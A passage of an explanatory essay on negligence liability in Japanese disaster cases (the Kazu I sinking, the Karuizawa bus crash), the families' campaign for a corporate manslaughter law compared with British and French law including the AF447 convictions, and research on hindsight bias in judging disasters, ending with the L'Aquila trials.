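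Katsurada Seiichi had bought the operator, Shiretoko Yuransen, in 2016 and was its only director. From March 2021 he was also its safety manager and operations manager. Under the company's safety rules, both the captain and the operations manager had to stop a trip if the weather was likely to pass set limits. If the captain consulted the operations manager and they disagreed, the boat had to stay in port. The table compares those limits with the forecast available at departure and with later estimates of the conditions the boat met, all from the judgment published by Courts of Japan.

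| | Limit for cancelling | Forecast for the trip | Estimated conditions on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 8 m/s | up to 15 m/s | up to about 10 m/s |
| Waves | 1 m | 2 m until noon, then 2.5 m | just over 1 m, rising to about 2 m |

The forecast wind was almost twice the limit, and the forecast waves were two to two and a half times the limit. These wave heights are averages of the highest third of waves, so some waves are much bigger. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *JTSB Digest No.45* (2024) estimates that a wave twice the stated height occurs roughly once every two hours.

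The weather office issued a wave advisory only 18 minutes before the boat left, but it had issued a wind advisory at 3.09 a.m. and had forecast since the previous morning that waves would build to 3 metres. The peninsula's three other tour-boat companies used the same limits and had not yet started their season. Several people from those companies warned the captain not to sail into the afternoon. At about 9 a.m. a fisherman told him to cancel the trip or turn back much sooner. The captain answered that the passengers had already gathered and that he would go as far as he could.

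Katsurada testified that he and the captain met at a restaurant that morning and agreed that the boat would be back by noon, which would have meant turning back well before the cape. The judges did not believe him. The captain had not told the receptionist, who would have had to warn passengers and prepare refunds, and he then sailed all the way to the cape. The captain had also spent much of the time of the supposed meeting moving paint on the company's other boat.

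The promise would not have helped Katsurada much even if the judges had believed it. The official forecast for the hours before noon was already well over both limits, so the rule required him to cancel the shorter trip too.

### The faulty hatch

At least 57 tonnes of seawater entered the boat through a hatch about 50 centimetres square in the foredeck. The lever that locked the hatch cover was faulty, and as the boat pitched, the cover swung open, broke its hinges and was lost. The judges accepted that a properly locked cover would have stayed shut, and that Katsurada could not have known about the fault. His lawyers argued that he therefore could not have foreseen the accident.

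The court replied that a defendant need only be able to foresee enough of the chain of events to have a reason to take the measure in question, which here was calling off the trip. Katsurada had to be able to foresee that strong wind and high waves would make it unsafe to sail and cause a fatal accident. The judges held that this was both necessary and sufficient, because anyone who could foresee it had reason to keep the boat in port, whatever the state of the hatch.

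The Minamata judges had reasoned the same way about the unidentified poison. If prosecutors had instead accused Katsurada of failing to repair the hatch, his ignorance of the fault would have been a strong defence.

The description was broad, and the court needed to show that the weather was the main cause of the sinking, for which it had good evidence. Inspection rules for small boats required a cover that would keep out wind and rain, but did not require the cover to lock. In tests with a model, an unlocked cover generally opened fully only in waves of about 1.5 metres or more. A boat that obeyed the one-metre limit could probably have sailed safely with the faulty lever.

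The judges agreed with the prosecutors that Katsurada could have foreseen two other kinds of accident. In the first, waves might throw passengers across the cabin or into the sea. The boat had no seat belts, and expert witnesses said it could roll about 36 degrees to each side every three seconds. In the second, the captain might lose control and hit a rock. He had never worked at sea before joining the company in 2020, and in June 2021 the same boat had run onto a reef under his command.

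The court convicted the head of the Kazu I's operator because he could foresee two kinds of accident, but a different kind occurred. Such a conviction needs a justification, and the court had a fair one. Sailing in that weather exposed the passengers to all of these dangers at once, and a single order to the captain would have removed them all.

The JR West presidents could not tell from the general danger of speeding trains which curve to protect, whereas the weather forecast in the Kazu I case pointed to danger for one boat on one morning.

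### When a slight possibility was enough

One expert witness testified that, with a sound hatch, he would certainly have brought the boat home in that day's conditions, and that about nine in ten others would have too. The defence took this to mean that there was no concrete danger of death. The judges answered that the witness had called an accident unlikely but had not denied that it was a realistic possibility. They wrote that Katsurada obviously had to prevent an accident even if the chance was slight, because the consequences would be so grave.

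Judges who applied the Kushiro court's reasoning to Fukushima might have convicted the TEPCO executives. The TEPCO judges wanted the warning to show a realistic possibility, while for the Kushiro judges it was enough that the evidence had not ruled one out.

But if one captain in ten would have failed to get back, the danger on a single three-hour trip was far greater than the roughly 0.2 per cent a year estimated for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The witness was speaking loosely, and a boat that fails to reach port does not always lose its passengers, but the difference is large enough that the comparison still holds.

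Cancelling the trip was also a much smaller measure than closing a power station. It would have cost Katsurada the fares of 24 passengers, and the company already had a procedure for it. The court's statement about slight possibilities makes sense for a precaution this cheap, but it would be a poor rule for shutting down a power station.

The defence also pointed out that other boats had come through waves of two or three metres. The judges dismissed this as reasoning from results, since a safe return does not prove that the trip was safe. The local fishermen's decisions about that day were better evidence. One skipper had cancelled the afternoon before, and another had planned from the start to be back soon after noon and returned even earlier.

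In sentencing Katsurada, the judges said he had habitually neglected his duties. He seldom took part in decisions about whether to sail, and was often away from the office when the rules required him to be there. On the morning of the sinking he learned that the office's radio aerial was broken, but he let the boat leave without making sure there was another reliable way to reach it. By 11.30 a.m. he was driving to another town to collect a relative from hospital.

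Katsurada appealed immediately, according to Jiji Press' *Hokkaido Boat Operator Gets 5 Yrs over Fatal 2022 Sinking*. He remains on bail, and the higher court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### The driver on the Usui Bypass

The Karuizawa case concerned a less visible danger, a driver's lack of skill. At 1.52 a.m. on 15 January 2016, a large bus taking students and other passengers from Tokyo to a ski resort was descending the Usui Bypass, a steep, winding mountain road. According to the Nagano District Court's judgment, published by Courts of Japan (2023), the driver tried to change down from fifth gear to fourth, failed, and left the bus in neutral, where its auxiliary brakes did not work. In about a minute its speed rose from 51 to 96 km/h. It went off the road at a curve it could not take at more than about 92 km/h. The crash killed 15 people, including both drivers, and injured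 26.

The company, ESP, began as a security firm and entered the bus business in 2014. By the time of the crash it had seven large buses and 18 drivers, including the president, Takahashi Misaku, and the operations manager, Arai Tsuyoshi.

Arai hired the driver on 29 December 2015. According to the Tokyo High Court (2026), the driver had driven large buses for about ten years, but for the last five he had driven only small ones, with a different type of gear lever. He told Arai about the gap, and Arai replied that the driver would have to get used to large buses again. Arai did not test the man's driving or obtain the results of an earlier aptitude test, which had found him hasty and not careful enough.

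The next day Arai sent him on a ski bus trip, with passengers aboard for the return journey. Two more trips followed. An experienced colleague went along each time, but the driver never drove the Usui Bypass. Arai heard that the first trip had gone without particular problems, and did not ask how the man had driven on the other two. The colleague on the third trip later testified to taking over after the driver put a wheel off the road once and missed two gear changes within a short time.

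Arai knew better practices from running another bus company, where he tested recruits in an empty bus and made sure that someone checked drivers in person before they left, even at night. At ESP, he had roll-call records filled in for checks that nobody had made.

Takahashi knew less about the driver, but he knew a lot about Arai. By 5 January Arai had told him that the driver had not driven large buses in his last job and was getting used to them alongside a colleague. Takahashi felt slightly uneasy but decided it would probably be all right. He had driven on overnight ski tours himself and knew that the mountain roads required skill. In February 2015 government inspectors had told both men that ESP was failing to check drivers before trips and to train new ones properly. The company replied with a written explanation that contained false statements, and Takahashi put his seal on it.

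The courts held that Arai should have made sure the driver was competent before letting him drive passengers, or at least found out how he had driven on the earlier trips. They held that Takahashi should have done this himself or made Arai do it. Inagaki Yuichi's note on the Nagano ruling, *未熟運転の避止としての監督義務*, therefore treats it as a case about supervisors' liability.

Both defendants argued that they could not have foreseen a licensed driver failing to use a working foot brake. Takahashi's lawyers added that no driving test would have revealed this failing. This is a serious argument about causation, since a test on a quiet road might well have gone smoothly. The colleague's account of the third trip weakens the argument because it suggests that the driver's trouble with the gears showed up quickly. The account is imperfect evidence, since the colleague at first told investigators a different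 story to protect people in the trade, but the mistakes he later described closely match the one that began the crash.

Takahashi also said that he had trusted Arai to manage the drivers. An executive can usually rely on a competent subordinate, but the inspection had given Takahashi specific reasons not to. He knew about the driver's inexperience, the difficult route and the failures in Arai's management, so the courts did not need Fujiki's theory to convict him, although his slight unease might bring it to mind.

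The Nagano court sentenced Takahashi to three years and Arai to four. After the High Court upheld both sentences, Arai appealed but Takahashi let the deadline pass, according to Ground News' *Karuizawa bus accident former bus company presidents prison sentence finalized* (2026). The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on Arai's appeal yet.

### Why these executives and not the others

| Case | Operator | Defendants' part in the decision | Existing rule | Cost of the measure |
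|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazu I | Two boats, three employees | Katsurada had to cancel trips in bad weather | Numerical limits on wind and waves | One trip's fares |
| Karuizawa | Seven large buses, 18 drivers | Arai assigned the driver; Takahashi accepted it | Duty to train and check drivers | A test and some training |
| JR West | More than 2,000 sharp curves | Presidents left it to the head of railway operations | None requiring ATS on curves | Small for one curve, large for all |
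| TEPCO | Major electricity company | Muto decided; the others learned of it later | None requiring a shutdown on such a forecast | Closing a nuclear plant |

The convicted men ran small firms, where the person in charge was close to the danger. Katsurada could have stopped the boat with one telephone call, and Takahashi could have asked to watch the new driver drive. Uncomfortably, this closeness makes prison more likely for the head of a small company than for the head of a large one, whose mistakes can kill many more people.

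Company size and an executive's distance from the decision do not explain all the results, however. Muto and Yamazaki were acquitted although the decisions were theirs to make. The president of Chisso, a large company, was convicted over an outlet that a subordinate had approved.

The practice of other companies matters more. Katsurada's competitors were staying in port, and the other bus companies in the Karuizawa evidence trained or tested new drivers before letting them carry passengers. The standard of the ordinary operator, which had protected the railway executives, counted against these three defendants.

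Katsurada's case was clearer still because his company had decided in advance when to stop. Its rule specified the danger, the measure and the person responsible, so the judges did not have to work these out after the accident. His lawyers objected that the limits were based partly on milder incidents, such as trips on which passengers could hardly walk, and did not mark the point at which people might die. The court replied that even milder weather could lead to a serious accident, and that this forecast was far above the limits. It did not have to decide whether a forecast of 8.5 m/s would have justified a conviction.

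The law required tour-boat operators to set limits and file them with the regional transport bureau, which could ask for unreasonable ones to be corrected. Shiretoko Yuransen therefore could not choose to write no limits, or very loose ones, as a company might otherwise think legally safer. The bureau's review, and the identical limits at the three competitors, gave the court good reason to treat the company's limits as a sensible standard. A limit that a company wrote for itself, with no outside check, would be weaker evidence of what an ordinary operator should do, though it would still show what the company thought dangerous.

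## The bereaved families' campaign for a corporate manslaughter law

Families who lost relatives in the Fukuchiyama Line derailment want Japan to make companies criminally liable for deaths their business causes. Professional negligence applies only to individuals, but at a large railway the knowledge needed to foresee an accident may be spread among departments that share little information.

### What no single person knew

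The best evidence of this at JR West came from outside the courts. Asano Yasakazu, a bereaved relative and urban planning consultant, persuaded the company to examine the accident jointly with the families and helped draw up recommendations. He died in October 2026, aged 84. According to the Kobe Shimbun obituary *浅野弥三一さん、巨大企業を動かした信念* (2026), he thought the bereaved had a duty to try to find out why the accident happened.

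The philosopher Nishimoto Yuki describes one result of this work in a conference presentation, *企業の刑事責任とCorporate Moral Agency* (2022). JR West had planned its automatic train stops without considering its decisions to raise speeds, introduce new trains and tighten the timetable. Engineers and senior managers worked separately, and nobody noticed that the trains were getting faster without a matching increase in protection.

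The facts held by different departments pointed to the danger much more clearly together than separately. But a court trying one executive could consider only what that person knew or should have found out.

### From study group to association

Some of the Fukuchiyama families formed a study group with lawyers, which grew into the Association for Realising Organisational Punishment (組織罰を実現する会). Its leader is Omori Shigemi, whose daughter died in the derailment. The deputy leader, Matsumoto Kunio, lost a relative in the Sasago Tunnel, where ceiling panels fell onto cars in December 2012 and killed nine people. The lawyer Tsukui Susumu runs the office. The advisers include the former prosecutor Gohara Nobuo and the retired judge Yasuhara Hiroshi, whom Japan Today described as advising people bereaved by bus and train accidents.

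The Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on the JR West presidents drew more attention to the campaign. Omori told The Japan Times that the judicial authorities had not fulfilled their role at all. In 2021 the association published a book setting out its draft law.

The Diet has not passed the law the families want. In *法人処罰論について* (2022), Iwao Naoya observes that other countries have changed their laws after disasters, while in Japan the debate about punishing companies revives with each wave of pollution cases or financial scandals. Iwao writes that part of the difficulty is that most people readily blame a company, but legislators have to find a way to write that blame into a statute.

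### The two articles

Under Article 1 of the draft, if a company's representative, agent or employee commits professional negligence in the course of its business and someone dies, the court fines the company up to ¥5 million. Article 2 allows a fine of up to the company's net assets in the previous business year. It does not apply to the state or local governments, which would apparently face only the ¥5 million maximum. The draft does not cover accidents that only injure people. Nishimoto says the proposal is also meant to reach organisations without legal personality, although the text refers only to corporations.

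A fine of ¥5 million would be five times the maximum for an individual, but it would have paid for protecting only about five of JR West's curves. A fine equal to a company's net assets could bankrupt it. The draft gives judges no guidance on choosing between these extremes. It also gives companies a reason to put dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

The draft is modelled on the dual-liability clause (*ryōbatsu kitei*), which is already common in Japanese law. When an employee breaks the Waste Management Act, for example, a court can punish both the employee and the company. The usual justification is that someone who can be identified with the company, such as its president, failed to choose or supervise the employee properly. The company escapes punishment if it proves its precautions were adequate. This reverses the normal burden of proof, but in 1965 the Supreme Court accepted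 the same presumption for existing dual-liability clauses.

In the derailment case, Nishimoto explains, the prosecution would first have to prove that the driver had been negligent. The court would then convict JR West unless the company proved that it had taken proper steps to prevent such an accident. Supporters expect this to bring out the truth, since a company trying to clear itself would have to explain its safety decisions in public.

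### Why the families put the British model aside

The families first thought of copying Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which Parliament passed to deal with much the same gap. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to be treated as the company's controlling mind.

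The 2007 Act removed the need to prove that any one manager committed a crime. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care to the victim. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach.

Paul Almond and Ryan Arthur, in *업무상 사망에 대한 사용자의 형사책임*, write that the Act was meant to deter companies from breaking safety law and to show the public that the government could control powerful firms. Shim Jae-jin, in *사업장 중대안전사고의 규율*, stresses the related aim of changing the attitudes of the British public, who tended not to see safety offences as real crimes. Shim contrasts the Act with the dual-liability clauses that South Korea relied on at the time, which punished a company only alongside an individual, and for breaking a particular regulation rather than for a culture that had caused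 the accident. South Korea has since adopted a stricter law, which took effect in January 2022.

Shim's criticism applies to much of the Japanese draft, which also depends on an individual's offence. The association seems to have accepted this limitation so that the law might pass. A British-style offence would require Japan to recognise negligence that belongs to the organisation alone, an idea that has long met resistance in Japanese criminal law. In 1939 the jurist Minobe Tatsukichi argued that ordinary crimes require a mind that can tell right from wrong, so a company could commit only administrative offences, such as failing to pay a tax. Dual-liability clauses avoid the problem by basing the company's liability on an individual's fault. The association still names the British offence as a model for later reform.

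British results suggest that a corporate manslaughter law would achieve less than the families might have hoped. British courts convicted fewer than thirty organisations in the Act's first decade, most of them small or medium-sized. The first was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a firm with about eight employees, which was convicted in 2011 and fined £385,000 after a trial pit collapsed on a young geologist. In a firm of that size, prosecutors can easily show what senior management did. Parliament passed the Act in response to disasters at large companies, but it has mostly been used against smaller employers, whose managers were already the easiest to convict.

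### Air France, Airbus and flight AF447

France has gone further against large companies. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered.

Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but a higher court sent Airbus and Air France to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittals, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

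The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults on which the court based its decision. Airbus had classed the failure of the probes as "major" when it should have classed it as "dangerous", which deprived the European regulator of the chance to order changes to procedures and training. Airbus had also been slow to warn airlines, and had not introduced a stall recovery procedure or a cockpit message identifying the failure to the crew in the first seconds. Air France had not trained its pilots for this failure and had made poor use of reports from crews who experienced it in 2008 and 2009.

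The judges found that each of the company's faults had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. Since 2000, French law has required a serious or deliberate fault to convict an individual who indirectly caused a death, but ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company.

The judges also rejected the defence that the pilots alone had caused the crash. Experts had told them that the aircraft could still have been saved at 35,000 feet. It is harder to know whether a startled crew would have followed a better procedure, and the 2023 acquittal shows that judges can reasonably disagree about this.

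The case may go on for years. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal, and announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Air France is appealing too. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that a lawyer for the families did not rule out a third hearing of all the evidence.

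If the convictions stand, they will show that a court can find two very large companies guilty without convicting any of their managers. They give less support to prosecuting companies over dangers nobody has yet seen, because probes had iced over on other flights, crews had reported it, and the case was about what the companies did with those reports. In that respect it is closer to Green Cross than to JR West or TEPCO.

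### Who pays the fine

A common objection to corporate punishment is that a company cannot go to prison and its fine falls on shareholders, employees and customers who did nothing wrong. TEPCO is an extreme example, because a large fine now would take money from a company that the state is supporting so that it can compensate victims. A government-backed fund has held a majority of TEPCO's voting rights since 2012.

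However, shareholders already bear the cost when bad management leads to damages, and they appoint the directors. The objection is stronger for customers who have no other supplier, but a regulator could answer it by refusing to let the company recover the fine through its prices.

Small fines avoid most of these problems but may not deter anyone. The maximum fine in France was less than €1,000 per company for each person killed, which Insurance Journal equated to a few minutes of either company's revenue. The families there cared more about the companies' reputations than the fines. Daniele Lamy, who heads the victims' association and whose son died in the crash, said that justice had "absolutely been done". In Brazil, Nelson Faria Marinho, who also lost a son and leads another association, remained unsatisfied, according to Newsday (2026).

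### Punishment and accident investigation

Accident investigators need people to admit mistakes, and people are less likely to do so if the admission may help convict them or their employer. Japan already has this problem, because employees can be prosecuted under Article 211. A corporate offence would give the company its own reason to control what employees tell investigators.

The government's accident investigation commission published its report on the JR West derailment on 28 June 2007. It later emerged that JR West had lobbied members of the commission and had not handed over some documents. The body that replaced the commission appointed a team to find out whether this had affected the report. The team wrote in *事故の再発防止に資する事故調査システムのあり方* that the commission's own weaknesses had also helped to cause the scandal, and that public trust in accident investigation had suffered.

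Omori went much further in a 2009 paper for that review. The report had described five similar accidents since 1974 but considered only two when it judged whether JR West could have foreseen the need for ATS. Omori thought even two were enough to make the danger foreseeable, and suspected the investigators of trying to shield JR West and the transport ministry. The judges in Yamazaki's case later distinguished the earlier derailments from this one, so the report's conclusion was at least defensible. But because of the lobbying, the families could not trust the report.

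Supporters of the draft can fairly reply that JR West tried to influence the investigators even when no corporate offence existed. They can add that the reversed burden of proof would reward a company for producing evidence, but only for evidence that helps it. An internal memo warning of danger would be more damaging than it is now. In Asano's joint inquiry, JR West discussed its planning failures without the threat of a fine, although the inquiry depended on the company's willingness to take part. A law could reduce the conflict by keeping statements made to accident investigators out of criminal trials, but the association's two articles contain no such rule.

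The draft also disadvantages front-line staff, because to convict JR West the prosecution would first have to prove that its dead driver committed a crime. In Paris the judges could convict the companies without blaming the pilots, whom Lamy said the verdict had rehabilitated. A law that grew out of anger at an organisation should not require prosecutors to first prove the guilt of its most junior employee.

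### Whether a company can be at fault

Some legal scholars object that punishing a company when no individual is guilty disconnects punishment from blame. Kawasaki Tomomi answers that negligence is the breach of a duty, and a company can have duties of its own. One is to maintain a working system for preventing harm, which may require more than any single president could do.

Nishimoto offers a philosophical defence, drawing on Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers agree that a curve needs ATS if and only if it is sharp and trains approach it fast. The first thinks both conditions are met, the second thinks the curve is sharp but trains approach it slowly, and the third thinks trains approach it fast but the curve is not sharp. Two of the three therefore think the curve is sharp, and two think trains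 approach it fast. If the company decides each point by majority, it is committed to installing ATS, although two of its three managers think ATS is unnecessary.

The example shows that a company's judgment can differ from its managers' judgments. It does not fit JR West exactly, because nobody there considered the two questions together and the company never reached a judgment. Kawasaki's argument is more useful, because the failure to connect safety planning with the timetable is itself a fault in the system.

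### Whether the law would have changed the results

| | Families' draft | British Act | French law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the offence | Professional negligence by someone in the company | Gross breach in how the organisation is managed | Negligence by the company's organs or representatives, even as an indirect cause |
| Burden of proof on the company's fault | Company | Prosecution | Prosecution |
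| Maximum fine for a death | ¥5 million, or up to the previous year's net assets | Unlimited | €225,000 |

The draft law would be easiest to use in cases where Japanese prosecutors already win convictions. The courts found both managers of the Karuizawa bus company guilty of professional negligence, so under the draft, prosecutors could have charged the company too with little extra evidence.

The JR West case is harder. According to Nishimoto, Kawasaki, Furukawa Nobuhiko and Matsumiya Takaaki have argued that the company would still have escaped liability, because its liability would have depended on negligence by its executives, and the courts found none. They are probably right if the case had again been about ATS on one curve. The evidence that cleared the presidents might well have satisfied a court even if the burden of proof had been reversed.

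But the driver's offence would also have raised the question of whether JR West had trained and supervised its drivers properly, which the executives' trials left aside. The company would have had to defend its tight timetable and its punitive treatment of crews who made mistakes, and it might have lost on that ground. The result would have depended on what counted as adequate precautions. Yoshida notes in *コンプライアンス・プログラムと法人処罰* (2023) that Japanese criminal law has no settled view of how to treat a company's compliance system, although company law already requires boards to deal with internal controls. Judges would probably have acquitted JR West if they compared it with an ordinary railway, but they might have convicted it if they held it to the standard of a leading one, since the Kobe District Court had already found its risk analysis below that standard.

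TEPCO would almost certainly have escaped liability. No operator at Fukushima Daiichi made a mistake comparable to the JR West train driver's, so prosecutors would have had to find an individual offender among the managers who dealt with the tsunami calculation, and the courts acquitted the most senior of them. Without an individual offence, TEPCO would not have had to prove anything about its precautions.

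A British-style offence would have suited the facts better. The prosecution would not have had to show which executive knew what, and could have covered the whole period from the 2002 assessment to the accident, including the six years before TEPCO calculated a tsunami height. Counting from 2002, TEPCO had much more time to take measures cheaper than a shutdown. But the prosecution would still have had to prove that failing to act on the warning was a gross breach, when the regulator and most of the industry had also declined to act on it. It would also have had to show that protective works would have stopped a tsunami much larger than the one forecast.

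The French approach might have come closest to convicting TEPCO, because the Paris judges treated giving poor information as a fault in itself. That resembles Justice Kusano's view that TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre result, and with a corporate offence, a court would not have to decide which executive had broken that duty. A Japanese court would still have to be sure that the regulator would have ordered protection if it had known of the result, and that the company could have foreseen the deaths when it stayed silent.

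## Hindsight bias in judging disasters

Everyone who judged the TEPCO executives, from the citizens' panel to the Supreme Court, knew that a tsunami had flooded Fukushima Daiichi. The executives did not know this when they made their decisions, and under the law they could be judged only on what they could have foreseen then. Any other rule would punish bad luck. If two power companies receive the same warning and respond in the same way, and a tsunami later strikes only one of them, that company's executives were no more careless than the other's.

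Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened, makes the rule hard to apply. The article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes it from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents were careless. Hindsight bias might lead a judge to overestimate how strongly the 2008 evidence pointed to a tsunami, and even a judge who estimated the danger correctly might think worse of the executives because of outcome bias.

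### How knowing the outcome changes judgments

The best-known experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them nothing about the outcome and told each of the others that one of the four had happened, whether or not it really had.

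In one group, students who did not know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average. Those who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then asked other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked students to guess what uninformed people had answered, the error was 8.7 points. A judge has a similar task when deciding what an executive could have foreseen.

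Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage on the war mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found that those who knew an outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of the people who knew the outcome gave it a higher rating than the average for those who did not. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues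 (2025) found no such effect, and Seda's team concluded that the original experiment had low replicability.

The two failures cast doubt on whether the bias appears in every group and with every story. But it has also appeared in newer experiments on negligence. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen report ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a farmer houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier, and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, and others that a storm flooded the houses and killed a worker and two children. Those who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. They also wanted a heavier punishment, and about two-thirds of that difference had nothing to do with how likely they thought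 the flood was or how negligent they thought the farmer was. Correcting a judge's estimate of the danger would therefore remove only part of the effect.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski ran the experiment most like a negligence trial. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge. The city could pay $100,000 a year for a winter operator, who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cost about $1 million, so the operator was worth paying for only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent.

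Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and only 6 of them (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. Another 26 heard almost the same testimony as a trial after a flood, and 15 of them (57.7 per cent) held the city liable for not having hired one.

Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that their trial was unrealistic in some ways, since the students did not deliberate as a jury and nobody told them about the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the difference. A criminal court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt should convict less readily. But most students in the courtroom thought the city had been negligent for a choice that three-quarters of those at the planning hearing also made.

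### Whether judges do better

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 American federal magistrate judges in 2001. In the part on hindsight, which Guthrie (2007) describes in *Misjudging*, the judges read about a prisoner whom a court had penalised for bringing a hopeless claim, and learned one of three results of the prisoner's appeal. They then said which result had been most likely. Among judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5 per cent said they would have predicted this. The figure was 27.8 per cent among those told that it had cancelled the penalty, and 40.4 per cent among those told that it had ordered a lighter one.

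This is weaker evidence about accidents than it seems, because judges learn something about the law when they hear how a higher court ruled, but they can't learn from a flood what evidence was available before it.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, judges who knew what harm had followed thought it more foreseeable, and therefore found negligence more often, than those who read the same case without learning the outcome. The judges were 31 years old on average, with one to eight years of trial experience, but older judges may not do much better. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed research on judges' mental shortcuts and found little sign that experience helps.

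Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked whether harm of some general kind had been foreseeable, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The German judges showed the bias when they considered a particular harm. Japan's requirement of concrete foreseeability also makes judges consider a particular harm, so the requirement may not protect defendants from hindsight bias by itself. This is weak evidence, however, because Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspected that the two groups had understood the general question differently.

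American judges resist hindsight bias well in one area, deciding whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that judges gave the same answers whether or not they knew that the search had turned up evidence. This is likely because the judges consulted earlier cases instead of estimating a probability.

### Which remedies work

Warning people about the bias does not help. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, a third group heard the trial, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Of these 25 students, 14 (56 per cent) still held the city liable. In earlier studies, urging people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers had also failed.

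Considering other outcomes seems to reduce hindsight bias more when people have to write down reasons why those outcomes might have happened. Simply thinking more does not help, according to Oeberst and Goeckenjan, because the bias comes from careful reasoning about causes. People look for facts that explain the event and neglect those that pointed to a different outcome. This is a problem for courts because a long trial gives judges plenty of time to build such an explanation.

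Kneer and Skoczen tested three ways to reduce hindsight bias. Asking people to estimate the danger before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to consider other outcomes. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been before it happened helped most. In the TEPCO case, though, the experts disagreed about that probability.

Hiding the outcome would be the most thorough remedy. Some American scholars have proposed splitting a trial, so that jurors assess the defendant's conduct before they learn about the harm. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think this is impossible in Germany, where the same judges must also decide whether the conduct caused a foreseeable harm. Japanese courts would face the same difficulty. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest instead giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had, but they admit that this cannot work in a famous case. It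 would not work in the TEPCO case, because every seismologist knows what happened in March 2011.

Changing the legal standard may not solve the problem either. In Bigus and Georgiou's model, auditors who expect judges to be biased by hindsight would probably take excessive care. Capping their liability, or holding them liable only for gross negligence, generally did not help.

### The L'Aquila prosecutions

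By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the city of L'Aquila in central Italy for months. On 31 March, six scientists and engineers met there with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection department. Enzo Boschi, who led the national geophysics institute, told the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, De Bernardinis had said that scientists saw no danger, because the small shocks were steadily releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people.

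On 22 October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) treats the verdict as a likely example of hindsight bias. According to the paper, the court claimed that the group should have known more than it did.

The trial judge, Marco Billi, had a better argument. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but he considered the risk foreseeable, given the area's history of destructive earthquakes, its fragile old buildings and the continuing shocks. He held that all seven had assessed this risk superficially and had helped to reassure the public. The convictions covered 29 deaths. Relatives testified that these victims had given up the local habit of going outdoors after a shock because the experts had calmed them.

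Hindsight could have distorted that testimony too. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A bereaved relative could likewise remember a television interview as more decisive than it had been.

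The appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers on 10 November 2014. It judged them by the science of the time and found no criminal fault in what they had said at the meeting. It blamed the reassurance on De Bernardinis alone, upheld his conviction for only some of the deaths, and reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed both the acquittals and his conviction on 20 November 2015.

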